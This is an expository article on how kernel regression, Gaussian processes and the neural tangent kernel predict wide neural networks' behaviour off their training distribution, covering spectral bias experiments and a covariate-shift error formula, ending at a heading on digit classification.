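# What kernel and Gaussian process theory predicts about neural networks far from their training data

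## Kernels, Gaussian processes and wide neural networks

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters that maps an input, such as an image, to an output, such as a score. Training changes the parameters in small steps, usually by gradient descent, until the outputs match the labels on a set of examples. These examples come from some distribution of inputs, but a network in use will eventually receive inputs that are *off distribution*, meaning that this distribution rarely or never produces them. A network with more parameters than examples can fit the same labels with many functions that disagree a short distance from the examples, so its behavior off distribution depends on which of these functions training produces.

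For most networks, nobody can write down in advance what they will predict far from their training data, but very wide networks are an exception. Under certain conditions, a very wide network ends training with the same predictions as kernel regression, apart from a term left over from its random starting point. Kernel regression is an older statistical method that gives the same predictions as a Gaussian process, and it has an exact formula for its output at every input, near the data or far from it. So for these networks we can forecast the output on unfamiliar inputs and then check the forecast.

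### Kernels and Gaussian processes

A kernel is a function k(x, x') that takes two inputs and returns a number for how similar they are. It has to be symmetric and positive definite, which means that for any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any real numbers c₁, …, cₙ the sum of all the terms cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) is never negative. Two kernels on the real line are enough to show most of what matters here:

- the squared-exponential kernel, k(x, x') = exp(−(x − x')² / 2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ is roughly the distance over which a function can change much;
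- the linear kernel, k(x, x') = 1 + xx'.

The squared-exponential kernel equals 1 for identical inputs and falls toward zero as they move apart. The linear kernel can be larger for inputs that are farther apart: it equals 2 for the pair (1, 1) and 201 for the pair (10, 20). "Similarity" therefore describes the linear kernel poorly, and it is safer to read k(x, x') as a measure of how much a label at one input informs the prediction at the other.

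A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A mean function (usually zero) and a kernel k specify it completely, where k(x, x') is the covariance between f(x) and f(x'). Choosing a kernel therefore means guessing, before seeing any data, what sort of function to expect.

Prediction then consists of conditioning this distribution on the data. Write X for the training inputs, y for their labels, K(X,X) for the matrix of kernel values among the training inputs, and K(x,X) for the row of kernel values between a new input x and the training inputs. If the labels carry no noise, the value at x is Gaussian with

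mean m(x) = K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ y

variance v(x) = k(x,x) − K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ K(X,x).

Noise in the labels adds its variance to the diagonal of K(X,X) and changes nothing else. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Regression*, a chapter of their textbook on Gaussian processes, point out two properties of these formulas that matter off distribution. First, the mean is a weighted sum of copies of the kernel, one centered on each training input, so the kernel's behavior far from those inputs limits what the mean can do there. Second, the variance depends on the locations of the observations but not on their values y, so the error bars stay the same even when the kernel fits the labels poorly, unless someone changes the kernel.

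### One observation, two kernels

Take the smallest possible data set, a single observation y = 2 at x = 1. The matrix K(X,X) shrinks to the number k(1,1), and the mean becomes

m(x) = 2 k(x,1) / k(1,1).

For the squared-exponential kernel with length scale 1, k(1,1) = 1 and k(3,1) = exp(−2) ≈ 0.135, so the prediction at x = 3 is 0.27. For the linear kernel, k(1,1) = 2 and k(x,1) = 1 + x, so the prediction is the line x + 1.

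| Kernel | Prediction at x = 3 | Prediction at x = 10 | Variance at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential, ℓ = 1 | 0.27 | practically 0 | about 1 |
| 1 + xx' | 4 | 11 | 40.5 |

Both functions pass exactly through the data, but they differ by 11 at x = 10 solely because of their kernels. With the squared-exponential kernel, the observation has no effect nine length scales away, so the mean and variance return to their prior values. With the linear kernel, every observation affects the prediction at every other input. The variance, (x − 1)²/2, grows without limit, and so does the prediction.

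The observation also does little to distinguish the two kernels. Before the data, the squared-exponential kernel gave the value 2 at x = 1 a probability density of 0.054, and the linear kernel gave it 0.104. This ratio of about two to one in favor of the linear kernel is weak evidence for choosing between predictions of 0 and 11. More data would help only if the inputs were spread widely enough for the two kernels to make different predictions.

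### The smallest function that fits

The same predictions can be described without probability. A kernel assigns each function a size, its *kernel norm*. For a weighted sum of kernel copies, f(x) = Σ aᵢk(x, xᵢ), the squared norm is the sum of all the terms aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ), and taking limits extends the definition to a larger class of functions. Kernel regression picks the function with the smallest norm among all those that fit the data. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) explain in detail why this function equals the mean of the Gaussian process in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*.

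The linear kernel illustrates this. The squared norm of the line w₁ + w₂x is w₁² + w₂². Many lines pass through the point (1, 2), including the constant 2 and the line 2x, which both have squared norm 4. The norm is smallest when the intercept and slope are equal, which gives the line 1 + x, with squared norm 2. Because this line has a slope of 1, the prediction rises to 11 at x = 10.

Kanagawa and colleagues show that the square root of the variance at x is the largest error the kernel method can make there when the true function has a norm of at most 1. At x = 10, this worst-case error is about 1 for the squared-exponential kernel and 6.4 for the linear one. The guarantee covers only functions with a small norm under the kernel. The error can be arbitrarily large for functions with larger norms or no finite norm.

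What makes a function large or small becomes clearer after splitting it into the kernel's basic patterns, its *eigenfunctions*. Given a distribution of inputs, a function φ is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ if averaging k(x, x')φ(x') over x' gives back λφ(x). Any function the kernel can represent is a sum of these patterns, each scaled to an average square of 1, and if the i-th pattern has coefficient cᵢ and eigenvalue λᵢ, the squared norm is

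c₁²/λ₁ + c₂²/λ₂ + …

A pattern with a small eigenvalue is expensive, and kernel regression uses it only when the data leave no cheaper way. With the squared-exponential kernel the small eigenvalues belong to rapidly oscillating functions, so the method has a built-in preference for slow variation, a *smoothness prior*. (The patterns with large eigenvalues are also the ones that gradient descent fits soonest.)

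A kernel's eigenfunctions and eigenvalues depend on the input distribution as well as the kernel. For the linear kernel and inputs with mean 0 and variance s², only two eigenfunctions have nonzero eigenvalues: the constant, with eigenvalue 1, and the straight line, with eigenvalue s². If the inputs are spread ten times as widely, the line's eigenvalue rises a hundredfold, even though the kernel is unchanged. A change in the test distribution can therefore alter which eigenfunctions matter most for the error, even when the predictor stays the same.

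### A random wide network is a Gaussian process

The link between neural networks and Gaussian processes appears before training, when the network's parameters are still random. In a network with one hidden layer of N units, each unit computes a nonlinear function of the input, called its activation. The output is the sum of these activations, each multiplied by a random weight with variance proportional to 1/N. The N terms are independent and have the same distribution, so by the central limit theorem their sum tends to a Gaussian as N grows. The same argument applied to several inputs at once shows that their outputs become jointly Gaussian, which is the defining property of a Gaussian process. Neal (1994) found this limit, and Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, derived the kernel explicitly for certain activation functions, which made it possible to calculate with the limit.

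Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended the result to deep networks, one layer at a time. The recursion starts from the kernel

σ_b² + σ_w² (x·x') / d,

where d is the number of input coordinates and σ_b² and σ_w² set the variances of the biases and weights. This is the linear kernel of the example, up to constants. Each later layer takes two Gaussian variables with the covariance that the layer before supplies, passes both through the activation function, averages their product, and applies the same two constants. The final kernel depends on the depth, the activation function and the two variances, and on no data whatever. On standard sets of handwritten digits and small photographs, the accuracy of trained networks approached that of the matching Gaussian process as the networks became wider.

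That comparison is only suggestive, because conditioning a Gaussian process on data corresponds to Bayesian inference over the network's weights, and people rarely train large networks that way.

### A trained wide network follows the neural tangent kernel

Gradient descent leads to a different kernel. Suppose a network with parameters θ has output f(x'), the label is y', and training takes one small step on the squared error for this example. The parameters move along the gradient ∇f(x') of the output with respect to θ, by an amount proportional to the error f(x') − y'. This also shifts the output at every other input x, by

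−η (f(x') − y') ∇f(x)·∇f(x'),

where η is the step size. The inner product ∇f(x)·∇f(x') measures how much training on x' changes the output at x. It is a kernel, the *neural tangent kernel* or NTK, and Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, gave it its name.

The kernel calculated for an ordinary network, the *empirical NTK*, is random at initialization and drifts during training because the gradients change as the parameters move. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the NTK at initialization tends to a fixed kernel and stays constant throughout training. Each weight moves by a vanishing amount, but there are so many weights that together they still change the output enough to fit the labels.

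With a constant kernel, training on squared error becomes a linear differential equation, and its solution after long training is

f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)),

where f₀ is the network at initialization and K is now the NTK. Put differently, training adds to the initial function the correction of smallest kernel norm that removes its errors on the training set.

The two-parameter model f(x) = w₁ + w₂x illustrates the formula. Its gradient with respect to the parameters is (1, x), so its NTK is exactly 1 + xx', and because the model is linear in its parameters, the formula holds without taking any limit. If the model starts at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.3 and is trained on the single observation y = 2 at x = 1, its initial output there is 0.2, so the error is 1.8 and the correction is 0.9(1 + x). The trained model is 1.4 + 0.6x, which passes through the observation and gives 7.4 at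 x = 10. Kernel regression gave 11, and the difference of 3.6 comes from the initial parameters.

This suggests splitting the formula into a part that depends on the labels, K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ y, and a part that depends on the random initialization, f₀(x) − K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ f₀(X). The label part is the kernel regression prediction. Far from the data, it vanishes if the kernel fades with distance and extrapolates if the kernel grows. The random part is zero at every training input, so its size elsewhere can't be judged from how well the network fits its training data. If the kernel fades, the random part approaches f₀(x) far from the data, so the network's output there is the same as before training. If the kernel grows, the random part can grow too, as in the example. The random part averages to zero over many initializations, so the mean of a large ensemble of networks follows the label part,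 though any single network may differ from it substantially.

The spread of such an ensemble is generally not a Gaussian process posterior, though it looks like one. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent* that f₀ has the covariance of the random-network kernel while the correction uses the NTK, so the variance of the trained outputs depends on both kernels. Training only the last layer recovers the Bayesian formula.

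*Beyond ReLU* (Holzmüller and Schölpple, 2026) analyzes the kernels of fully connected networks for inputs on a sphere, where the eigenfunctions are the same polynomials for every such network and only the eigenvalues differ. For networks with biases and the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, the NTK's eigenvalues on the ordinary two-dimensional sphere fall off as the inverse cube of the polynomial degree, at any depth. Infinitely smooth activations such as tanh give eigenvalues that fall faster than any power, so their kernels penalize rapid variation much more strongly. Because all points on a sphere have the same length, these results cover inputs in new directions but not inputs far larger than any in training.

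### When the formula applies

Lee, Xiao and colleagues proved that the gap between a wide network and its linear approximation stays within a constant times 1/√n throughout training, where n is the width of the hidden layers. Their theorem assumes squared-error loss and random weights scaled so that a layer's output neither grows without limit nor shrinks to zero as units are added. It requires λ_min to be above zero and the learning rate to stay below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the NTK on the training set. Depth must also be small relative to width, because in networks that are deep relative to their width the NTK varies greatly from one initialization to the next.

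The theorem also requires test inputs to have length at most 1, which matters a great deal off distribution. The result extends to any bounded region if the network is wide enough for that region, but a network of fixed width is not guaranteed to follow the formula as its input moves arbitrarily far from the origin.

The experiments also test the theory fairly close to the training data. Lee, Xiao and colleagues trained 100 networks of width 8,192 on 128 examples, and the mean and variance of the outputs closely matched the theory along a line connecting two training inputs. Jacot and colleagues trained on four points of a circle and found outputs close to the predicted distribution over the rest of the circle, even at width 50. These are good tests of the formula between training points, but they don't test it at x = 10.

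The restriction to squared error matters because language models and most classifiers train on cross-entropy, which penalizes a low probability for the correct class. When each label puts all its probability on one class, cross-entropy keeps falling as the outputs grow without bound, and the parameters eventually move too far for the linear approximation to hold. In *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) proved that a penalty on the distance from the initial parameters prevents this, as does label smoothing, which gives every class some probability. With either remedy, the trained network can again be described explicitly in terms of the NTK. The result does not cover classifiers trained to the end without either one.

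Training in which the NTK stays nearly constant is called the *kernel regime*, or lazy training. In *feature learning*, by contrast, the network's internal representations change to suit the task, and the NTK changes with them. Width alone does not determine the regime, because even infinitely wide networks learn features if their initial weights and learning rates are scaled differently. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) argue in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* that this two-way split is too crude, since in the kernel regime the change in each hidden unit vanishes but the combined change across a layer does not. They are probably right about the hidden layers, but this does not affect the forecast, because the output formula only requires the NTK to stay constant.

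This distinction matters in practice for predicting behavior off distribution. In the kernel regime, the similarity measure is fixed before the network sees any labels, so one can calculate from the architecture and the data what the network will do on an unusual input. Under feature learning, the labels help shape the similarity measure. One can still learn something from the empirical NTK of the trained network, but since it can only be computed after training, it is more useful for explaining the network's behavior than for predicting it. Real networks do leave the kernel regime, some by a wide margin.

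### Three kinds of off-distribution input

"Off distribution" covers situations that put quite different demands on the formula.

In a *reweighting of familiar inputs*, the test distribution produces the same inputs as the training distribution but in different proportions. A digit classifier might learn from equal numbers of every digit and then read forms with many zeros. Each test input still has training examples near it. The trained function is the same, so the shift changes only how much each error counts in the average.

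*Values outside the training range* include x = 10 in the example where the only observation is at x = 1. No training input is close, so the prediction depends on how the kernel behaves at a distance and on what remains of f₀.

*Unseen combinations of familiar features* are a less obvious case. Suppose objects vary in color and shape, with red and square coded as +1, blue and circular as −1. The training set has a red square with label 5, a red circle with label 4 and a blue square with label 3. It has no blue circle, though it includes both the color and the shape. With the linear kernel 1 + x₁x₁' + x₂x₂', the effects of color and shape add up, and the prediction for the blue circle is 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. Now let the kernel give equal weight to the product of the two features, k = (1 + x₁x₁')(1 + x₂x₂'). Any two different objects then have similarity zero, and the prediction is 0. The predictions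 differ because the linear kernel rules out any interaction between color and shape, while the second kernel penalizes an interaction no more than it penalizes their separate effects. Distance does not explain the difference, since the blue circle is no farther from the origin than the other three objects.

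## Learning a sum of sine waves: why smooth components come first

Kernel theory predicts both the final function a wide network learns and the path training takes to reach it. The network should first fit patterns with large eigenvalues, which for most common kernels are the slowly varying ones. This tendency is known as *spectral bias* or the *frequency principle*. Sine waves are a convenient test because each has a single frequency, so an experimenter can train a network on a sum of them and watch it learn them one by one.

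### The experiment

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) summed ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, …, 50 and random phases to make a target function on the interval from 0 to 1. They trained a six-layer ReLU network with 256 units per layer on 200 evenly spaced points for 80,000 steps of Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. Every step used all 200 points, so random sampling of examples could not affect the order in which the network learned the frequencies. Every 100 steps, they took the Fourier transform of the network's output and compared its strength at each of the ten frequencies with the target's.

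On average over ten runs, the network matched the low frequencies first and the high ones last, both when all ten waves had the same amplitude and when the amplitude rose from 0.1 at frequency 5 to 1 at frequency 50. The order held in the second case even though the highest-frequency wave contributed a hundred times as much to the initial squared error as the lowest-frequency one.

In a second test, Rahaman and colleagues shifted the parameters of a fully trained network by a fixed distance in a random direction, repeated this for 100 directions, and measured how much of each sine wave remained in the output. The high frequencies weakened after shifts that left the low ones mostly intact. Their explanation is that a rapidly oscillating output depends on precise coordination among many parameters, so only a small volume of parameter space produces it.

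Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018), in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, found the same order independently and named it the frequency principle. One of their targets was a rounded version of sin x + 2 sin 3x + 3 sin 5x. The order held for tanh and ReLU networks with one to tens of hidden layers, under both plain gradient descent and Adam.

The tendency to learn smooth components first became hard to see when the initial weights were large. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the untrained network's output was nearly flat, and the trained network predicted well between its 600 training points. With a standard deviation of 10, the untrained output fluctuated wildly. Training still fitted the 600 points, but the fluctuations between them remained. These remaining fluctuations look like the random part of the kernel formula.

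### Why the order follows the eigenvalues

In the kernel regime the order follows from a short calculation. Write r for the list of errors f(xᵢ) − yᵢ on the training set. A gradient step on all the examples adds up the shifts that defined the NTK, and so changes r by

−η K(X,X) r,

where η is the step size. Now split r into eigenvectors of the matrix K(X,X), which are the kernel's eigenfunctions sampled at the training inputs. If cᵢ is the coefficient of the i-th eigenvector and λᵢ its eigenvalue, each step multiplies cᵢ by 1 − ηλᵢ. After t small steps,

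cᵢ(t) ≈ cᵢ(0) exp(−ηλᵢt).

Each component shrinks independently at its own rate. The starting size cᵢ(0) scales the error but doesn't change the fraction left at time t, which is why giving the high-frequency waves larger amplitudes did not make the network learn them before the low-frequency ones.

Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) calculated the eigenvalues for a two-layer ReLU network with biases, whose first layer is trained on points spread evenly around a circle, in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*. The eigenfunctions are sines and cosines. Up to a constant that only sets the unit of time, the eigenvalue at frequency k is 1/(π²k²) for odd k ≥ 3 and (k² + 1)/(π²(k² − 1)²) for even k ≥ 2. The eigenvalue is 0.00766 at frequency 4 and 0.000525 at frequency 14, a ratio of 14.6.

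| Time (step size × steps) | Error left at frequency 4 | Error left at frequency 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47% | 95% |
| 391 | 5% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 59% |
| 5,707 | practically 0 | 5% |

At time 391 the network has learned nearly all of the slow wave and very little of the fast one. Stopping training there would give a smoothed version of the target. If the fast wave were noise in the labels, this smoothing would be an improvement, which is the usual explanation of why stopping training early can help.

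Basri and colleagues also trained a real network on the sum of these two waves. It fitted frequency 4 after about 50 epochs (passes through the data) and the whole function after about 22,000. The ratio of these counts is 440, thirty times the ratio predicted from the eigenvalues. The counts describe plots of the output and have no common error threshold, so they are a poor test of the formula. Still, the mismatch is a reason not to treat eigenvalue ratios as exact timings.

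In a better test, they used one frequency at a time and counted the epochs until the error fell to 5% of its initial value. The theory predicts that this number grows as k². The measured exponent was 1.94 for the two-layer network, 1.94 for a network with five hidden layers and 2.11 for one with ten hidden layers and skip connections. On an ordinary sphere, where the prediction is k³, the exponents were 2.87 for a shallow network and 3.13 for a deep one. The researchers fitted the overall time scale to the data, so only the growth with frequency tests the theory. That prediction held up well even in networks much narrower than the theory assumes.

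The same calculation does not explain the parameter-noise result. In the linear approximation, a small random shift of the parameters adds a random function whose covariance is proportional to the kernel. This function has most of its strength at low frequencies, so it should disturb the slow waves most, but Rahaman and colleagues saw the fast waves disturbed instead. A kernel fixed at initialization evidently does not capture how their network responded to the shifts.

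That need not undermine the order of learning, because *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) derives a version of it for deep networks from the smoothness of the network function, without assuming a fixed kernel.

### What sets the eigenvalues

The bias is stronger when the eigenvalues fall faster with frequency. Bietti and Mairal (2019) proved in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* that for a two-layer ReLU network on inputs of length 1 with p coordinates, the eigenvalues fall as k⁻ᵖ at high frequencies k. A wave of ten times the frequency therefore takes about 100 times as long to learn on a circle (p = 2) and about 1,000 times as long on an ordinary sphere (p = 3). If only the last layer trains, the eigenvalues fall at least as fast as k⁻ᵖ⁻², so training the first layer as well weakens the bias. Geifman, Galun and colleagues (2022) showed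 in *On the Spectral Bias of Convolutional Neural Tangent and Gaussian Process Kernels* that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, also have eigenvalues that fall as a power of frequency.

The activation function also matters. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods*, a review by Xu, Zhang and Cai (2025), analyzes a network with one hidden layer of tanh units. A unit with input weight w contributes to the gradient at frequency k through a factor of roughly exp(−πk / 2|w|). This factor falls more slowly with k when the weights are large, which fits the less distinct order of learning that Xu and colleagues had seen with large initial weights.

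The preference for smooth functions is a property of particular network designs, including the common ones. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) predicted from theory that replacing ReLU with a triangular bump, the "hat" function, would eliminate this bias, and experiments confirmed it.

Learning time also depends on the density of the training data. In *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020) studied points spread unevenly around the circle. They found that the time to learn a wave of frequency k near a point x grows as k²/p(x), where p(x) is the density of training data there. A wave of frequency 4 in a sparse region therefore takes as long to learn as one of frequency 14 in a region with about twelve times the density. The eigenfunctions also oscillate faster where data are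 dense, with a local frequency proportional to the square root of the density.

As a result, no single stopping time filters out the same frequencies everywhere. In one of the paper's examples, the network needed 40 epochs to fit the slow component in the sparse region, and by then it had fitted most of the fast component in the dense one.

### Image classifiers, and two meanings of frequency

A photograph has frequencies of its own, and they are easy to confuse with those of the function that classifies it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, separate the two. *Image frequency* describes how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next, so a uniform gray picture has only frequency zero and a sharp edge has high frequencies. *Response frequency*, or function frequency, describes how quickly the classifier's output changes as the brightness of the pixels changes.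 A classifier could respond smoothly to pictures full of sharp edges, or erratically to blurred ones. Spectral bias concerns the function. (A function with strong high frequencies can change its output after a tiny change to the input, which is where smoothness meets robustness.)

A full Fourier transform is infeasible in thousands of dimensions, so Xu and colleagues averaged each image's label with those of nearby images. They treated this average as the low-frequency part of the target and the remainder as the high-frequency part. On handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the error on the low-frequency part fell much faster.

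In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) used two methods to study more accurate classifiers. In the first, they added a sine wave to the CIFAR-10 training labels by moving some probability from the correct class to the others. The amount they moved for each image was a sine function of the length of its pixel vector. They then compared the network's loss on validation images with clean labels and with labels containing the same wave. Once the network starts to learn the wave, its loss on the labels containing the wave is lower than it would otherwise be. Networks started to learn the lowest-frequency waves almost immediately and did not learn the highest-frequency ones within 250 epochs. Wider networks learned a given wave more easily.

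In the second method, which leaves the labels unchanged, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues blended one validation image gradually into another, usually in 50 to 100 steps, and measured how much of the change in the classifier's output came from high frequencies. During training, this share rose along paths between images of different classes, as spectral bias would suggest, but fell along paths between images of the same class. More accurate CIFAR-10 classifiers generally had a wider gap between the two shares, whether the accuracy came from the architecture, more data or longer training.

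On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the gap also widened, though in some architectures the within-class frequency rose as well, but more slowly than the between-class frequency. "Low frequencies first" therefore describes a good classifier too simply, because the classifier ends up flat inside each class and steep at the boundaries. A blend of two photographs is also an unusual input, so these measurements partly reflect how the networks behave off distribution.

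Image frequency still affects learning. When Fridovich-Keil and colleagues ran the label wave along chosen directions in pixel space, the network learned it most easily along patterns of low but nonzero image frequency, the directions in which natural photographs vary most. They leave open whether the cause is the density of data, the smaller amplitude of high-frequency patterns in photographs or the convolutional architecture.

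Hacohen and Weinshall (2022), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, isolated a related effect in deep networks without activation functions, which can represent only linear functions. These networks learn fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most, whatever the labels. The linear kernel's eigenvalues are also largest along these directions. Two linear functions can be equally smooth and still take very different times to learn. In general, the eigenvalue determines how fast a component is learned, and frequency predicts that speed well only when the data are spread fairly evenly.

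Spectral bias also appears in practical tasks such as time series forecasting. *FreIE* (2025) found it in both linear and nonlinear models, and changing the activation function did little to remove it. According to *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), correlation between successive values brings the bias back even in KANs, networks that learn their activation functions.

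### Transformers and newer optimizers

Most of this evidence comes from small networks or image classifiers. The calculation above also assumes plain gradient descent, and other optimizers can change the order in which components are learned. Suppose each step multiplies the errors by the inverse of K(X,X) before applying the gradients, as an idealized second-order method does. Then r changes by −ηr, and every component shrinks at the same rate. In the kernel regime, this method still reaches the same final function as gradient descent, because its steps remain combinations of the same training gradients. Adam rescales each parameter separately, so it can change both the final function and the order.

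In practice, the bias seems to persist under popular optimizers. *Blockwise Stabilized Adaptive Cubic Regularization with Subsolvers via Recurrence* (2026) reports that high frequencies still lag by orders of magnitude under Adam, its variant AdamW, and Muon, a newer method that evens out the directions of each weight update. It attributes the lag to these methods ignoring the curvature of the loss, and it reduces the bias with a second-order method in networks that store signals such as images as functions of position. But the review by Xu and colleagues also reports the bias under quasi-Newton methods, which do estimate curvature. Using curvature therefore probably weakens the bias but doesn't reliably remove it.

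There is also some evidence that Muon learns more evenly. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025), it learned the strong and weak components of imbalanced data more equally than the optimizers it was compared with. *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026) analyzes matrix factorization and finds no simple ranking of optimizers by the strength of their bias. Muon can speed up the learning of weak components and also quickly remove unsupported ones, and Adam's numerical-stability constants affect how strongly depth suppresses small components. These components are directions in a matrix, so the result carries over to the frequencies of a function only by analogy.

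For transformers, the architecture behind language models, frequency has no direct meaning because the inputs are sequences of symbols. Instead, researchers usually use *sensitivity*, the number of positions in an input where changing the symbol changes the output. On logical inputs, low sensitivity goes with a preference for low-degree polynomials. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that on long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function that has some completely insensitive inputs. Trained transformers can still learn the function FIRST at practical lengths, even though it depends only on the first symbol and is therefore sensitive at every input. The bias toward low sensitivity exists at initialization, but it is a weaker guide to what training can achieve than the proof suggests.

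### The order of learning away from the data

All of these learning speeds describe errors on the training distribution. Rahaman and colleagues even measured the sine-wave network on the same 200 points they had trained it on. To say anything off distribution, which here means in gaps between the training inputs or beyond their range, we have to follow the eigenfunctions there. With plentiful data, the network at time t is

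f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ aᵢ (1 − exp(−ηλᵢt)) φᵢ(x),

where aᵢ is the coefficient of the initial error, target minus f₀, along the eigenfunction φᵢ. The equation that defines an eigenfunction also fixes the value of φᵢ at inputs far from the data. The eigenvalue says when a component arrives, but its effect at x depends on φᵢ(x).

Suppose the target is y = x, the inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and the model starts at zero. Under the linear kernel 1 + xx', the function y = x has eigenvalue 0.25. When 5% of the initial error remains, the typical error on the training distribution is 0.025, but at x = 10 the model predicts 9.5, an error of 0.5. Under the squared-exponential kernel with length scale 1, k(10, x') is practically zero for every likely training input, so the model stays near 0 at x = 10 for any realistic training time. Both kernels fit slow variation first, but their predictions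 at x = 10 differ by more than 9.

The forecast can work well in a gap in the training data. Basri and colleagues (2019) trained a deep network on points from a slowly varying function, with a stretch of data missing. The network filled the gap with a low-frequency curve, even where a more direct path would have joined the two sides.

In *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I*, Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tackled a more demanding problem, recovering functions that describe correlations in certain physical theories. They gave a small network an equation linking the function's value at z to its value at 1 − z, its behavior near z = 0, and one known value. Infinitely many functions satisfy these conditions, but the network came within a few percent of the right one across many theories. They attribute this to the correct functions being unusually smooth. Tanh and a similar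 smooth activation did better than ReLU, so the choice of kernel mattered here too.

Success of this kind depends on the target being smooth in the same sense as the kernel, and on the initial function not distorting the network's predictions. Rahaman and colleagues trained two networks that differed only in their random starting weights to classify points along a flower-shaped curve with 20 petals. Both classified points on the curve almost perfectly but disagreed substantially over much of the surrounding plane.

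A network can also fit its data perfectly and still make predictable errors. Without biases, a two-layer ReLU network on the circle cannot represent odd frequencies from 3 upward. Basri and colleagues trained the second layer of such a network on 51 points from cos 3θ. The network fit every point using only even frequencies. A function made of even frequencies has the same value at opposite points of the circle, while cos 3θ changes sign between them. So directly across from each training point, the network's output was the negative of the correct value.

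## Handwritten digits under a shifted test distribution: a formula for the error

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) derives a formula for the average squared error of kernel regression under *covariate shift*, where test inputs come from a different distribution than training inputs but the correct label for each input stays the same. The formula combines the kernel's eigenvalues with the size of its eigenfunctions on the test inputs. The main experiment reweights familiar images, which is the mildest kind of shift, but the formula also helps explain why inputs that the training distribution never produces are so much harder.

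### How much of each pattern the examples teach

Suppose P training examples come at random from the training distribution. Kernel regression minimizes the squared error on them plus λ times the squared kernel norm, where the number λ is called the *ridge*. A ridge of zero gives back the exact fit of the earlier examples. Since λ now stands for the ridge, write ηᵢ for the eigenvalue of the pattern φᵢ, and aᵢ for the coefficient of that pattern in the target function. Averaged over many training sets, the prediction at x is

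f*(x) = Σ sᵢaᵢφᵢ(x), with sᵢ = Pηᵢ / (Pηᵢ + κ).

The share sᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and tells how much of the pattern P examples teach. It reaches one half when Pηᵢ equals κ, so κ acts as a threshold. Its value solves the equation

κ = λ + κ Σ ηᵢ / (Pηᵢ + κ).

With no ridge, this equation implies that the shares add up to P. The kernel can then learn the equivalent of a hundred complete patterns from a hundred examples, and the eigenvalues determine each pattern's share. Patterns too weak for the data to resolve act as an additional ridge, so κ is always larger than λ.

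Take κ = 1, P = 100 and two patterns, an easy one with eigenvalue 0.1 and a hard one with eigenvalue 0.001. The examples teach 10/11 ≈ 0.91 of the easy pattern and 1/11 ≈ 0.09 of the hard one. (If the kernel has no other patterns, a ridge of 0.99 makes κ exactly 1.)

### The overlap matrix

The effect of the missing parts on the test error depends on how large each pattern is on the test inputs and whether different patterns tend to have the same sign there. The *overlap matrix* measures both through its entries Oᵢⱼ, the averages of φᵢ(x)φⱼ(x) over the test distribution. If the test distribution equals the training distribution, every diagonal entry is 1 and every other entry is 0. A diagonal entry of 2 means that the pattern's average square is twice as large in testing as in training. A nonzero entry off the diagonal means that two patterns that were uncorrelated in training are correlated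 in testing, so errors in them can reinforce or cancel each other.

The squared error of the average prediction is then

B = Σ Oᵢⱼ (1 − sᵢ)aᵢ (1 − sⱼ)aⱼ,

summed over all pairs i and j. If both patterns in the example have coefficient 1, the missing parts are 0.09 of the easy pattern and 0.91 of the hard one.

| Test distribution | Easy entry | Hard entry | Mixed entry | Error B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
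| Same as training | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Easy pattern weighted double | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Hard pattern weighted double | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.66 |
| Hard pattern weighted half | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Hard pattern double, patterns correlated | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.74 |

Doubling the weight of the hard pattern nearly doubles the error, while doubling the weight of the easy one hardly changes it.

These figures leave out the variance, the part of the error that comes from differences between one random training set and another. The full formula adds

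V = γ′/(1 − γ) × (ε² + Σ (1 − sᵢ)²aᵢ²),

where ε² is the variance of the label noise, γ is the sum of all sᵢ² divided by P, and γ′ is the same sum with each term multiplied by Oᵢᵢ. With noiseless labels V stays below 0.02 in every row. With noisy labels it can matter more, and it responds to the shift differently from B. Noise enters the prediction through the patterns that the kernel learns well, so a test distribution that emphasizes the easy pattern increases V.

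### Eights and nines

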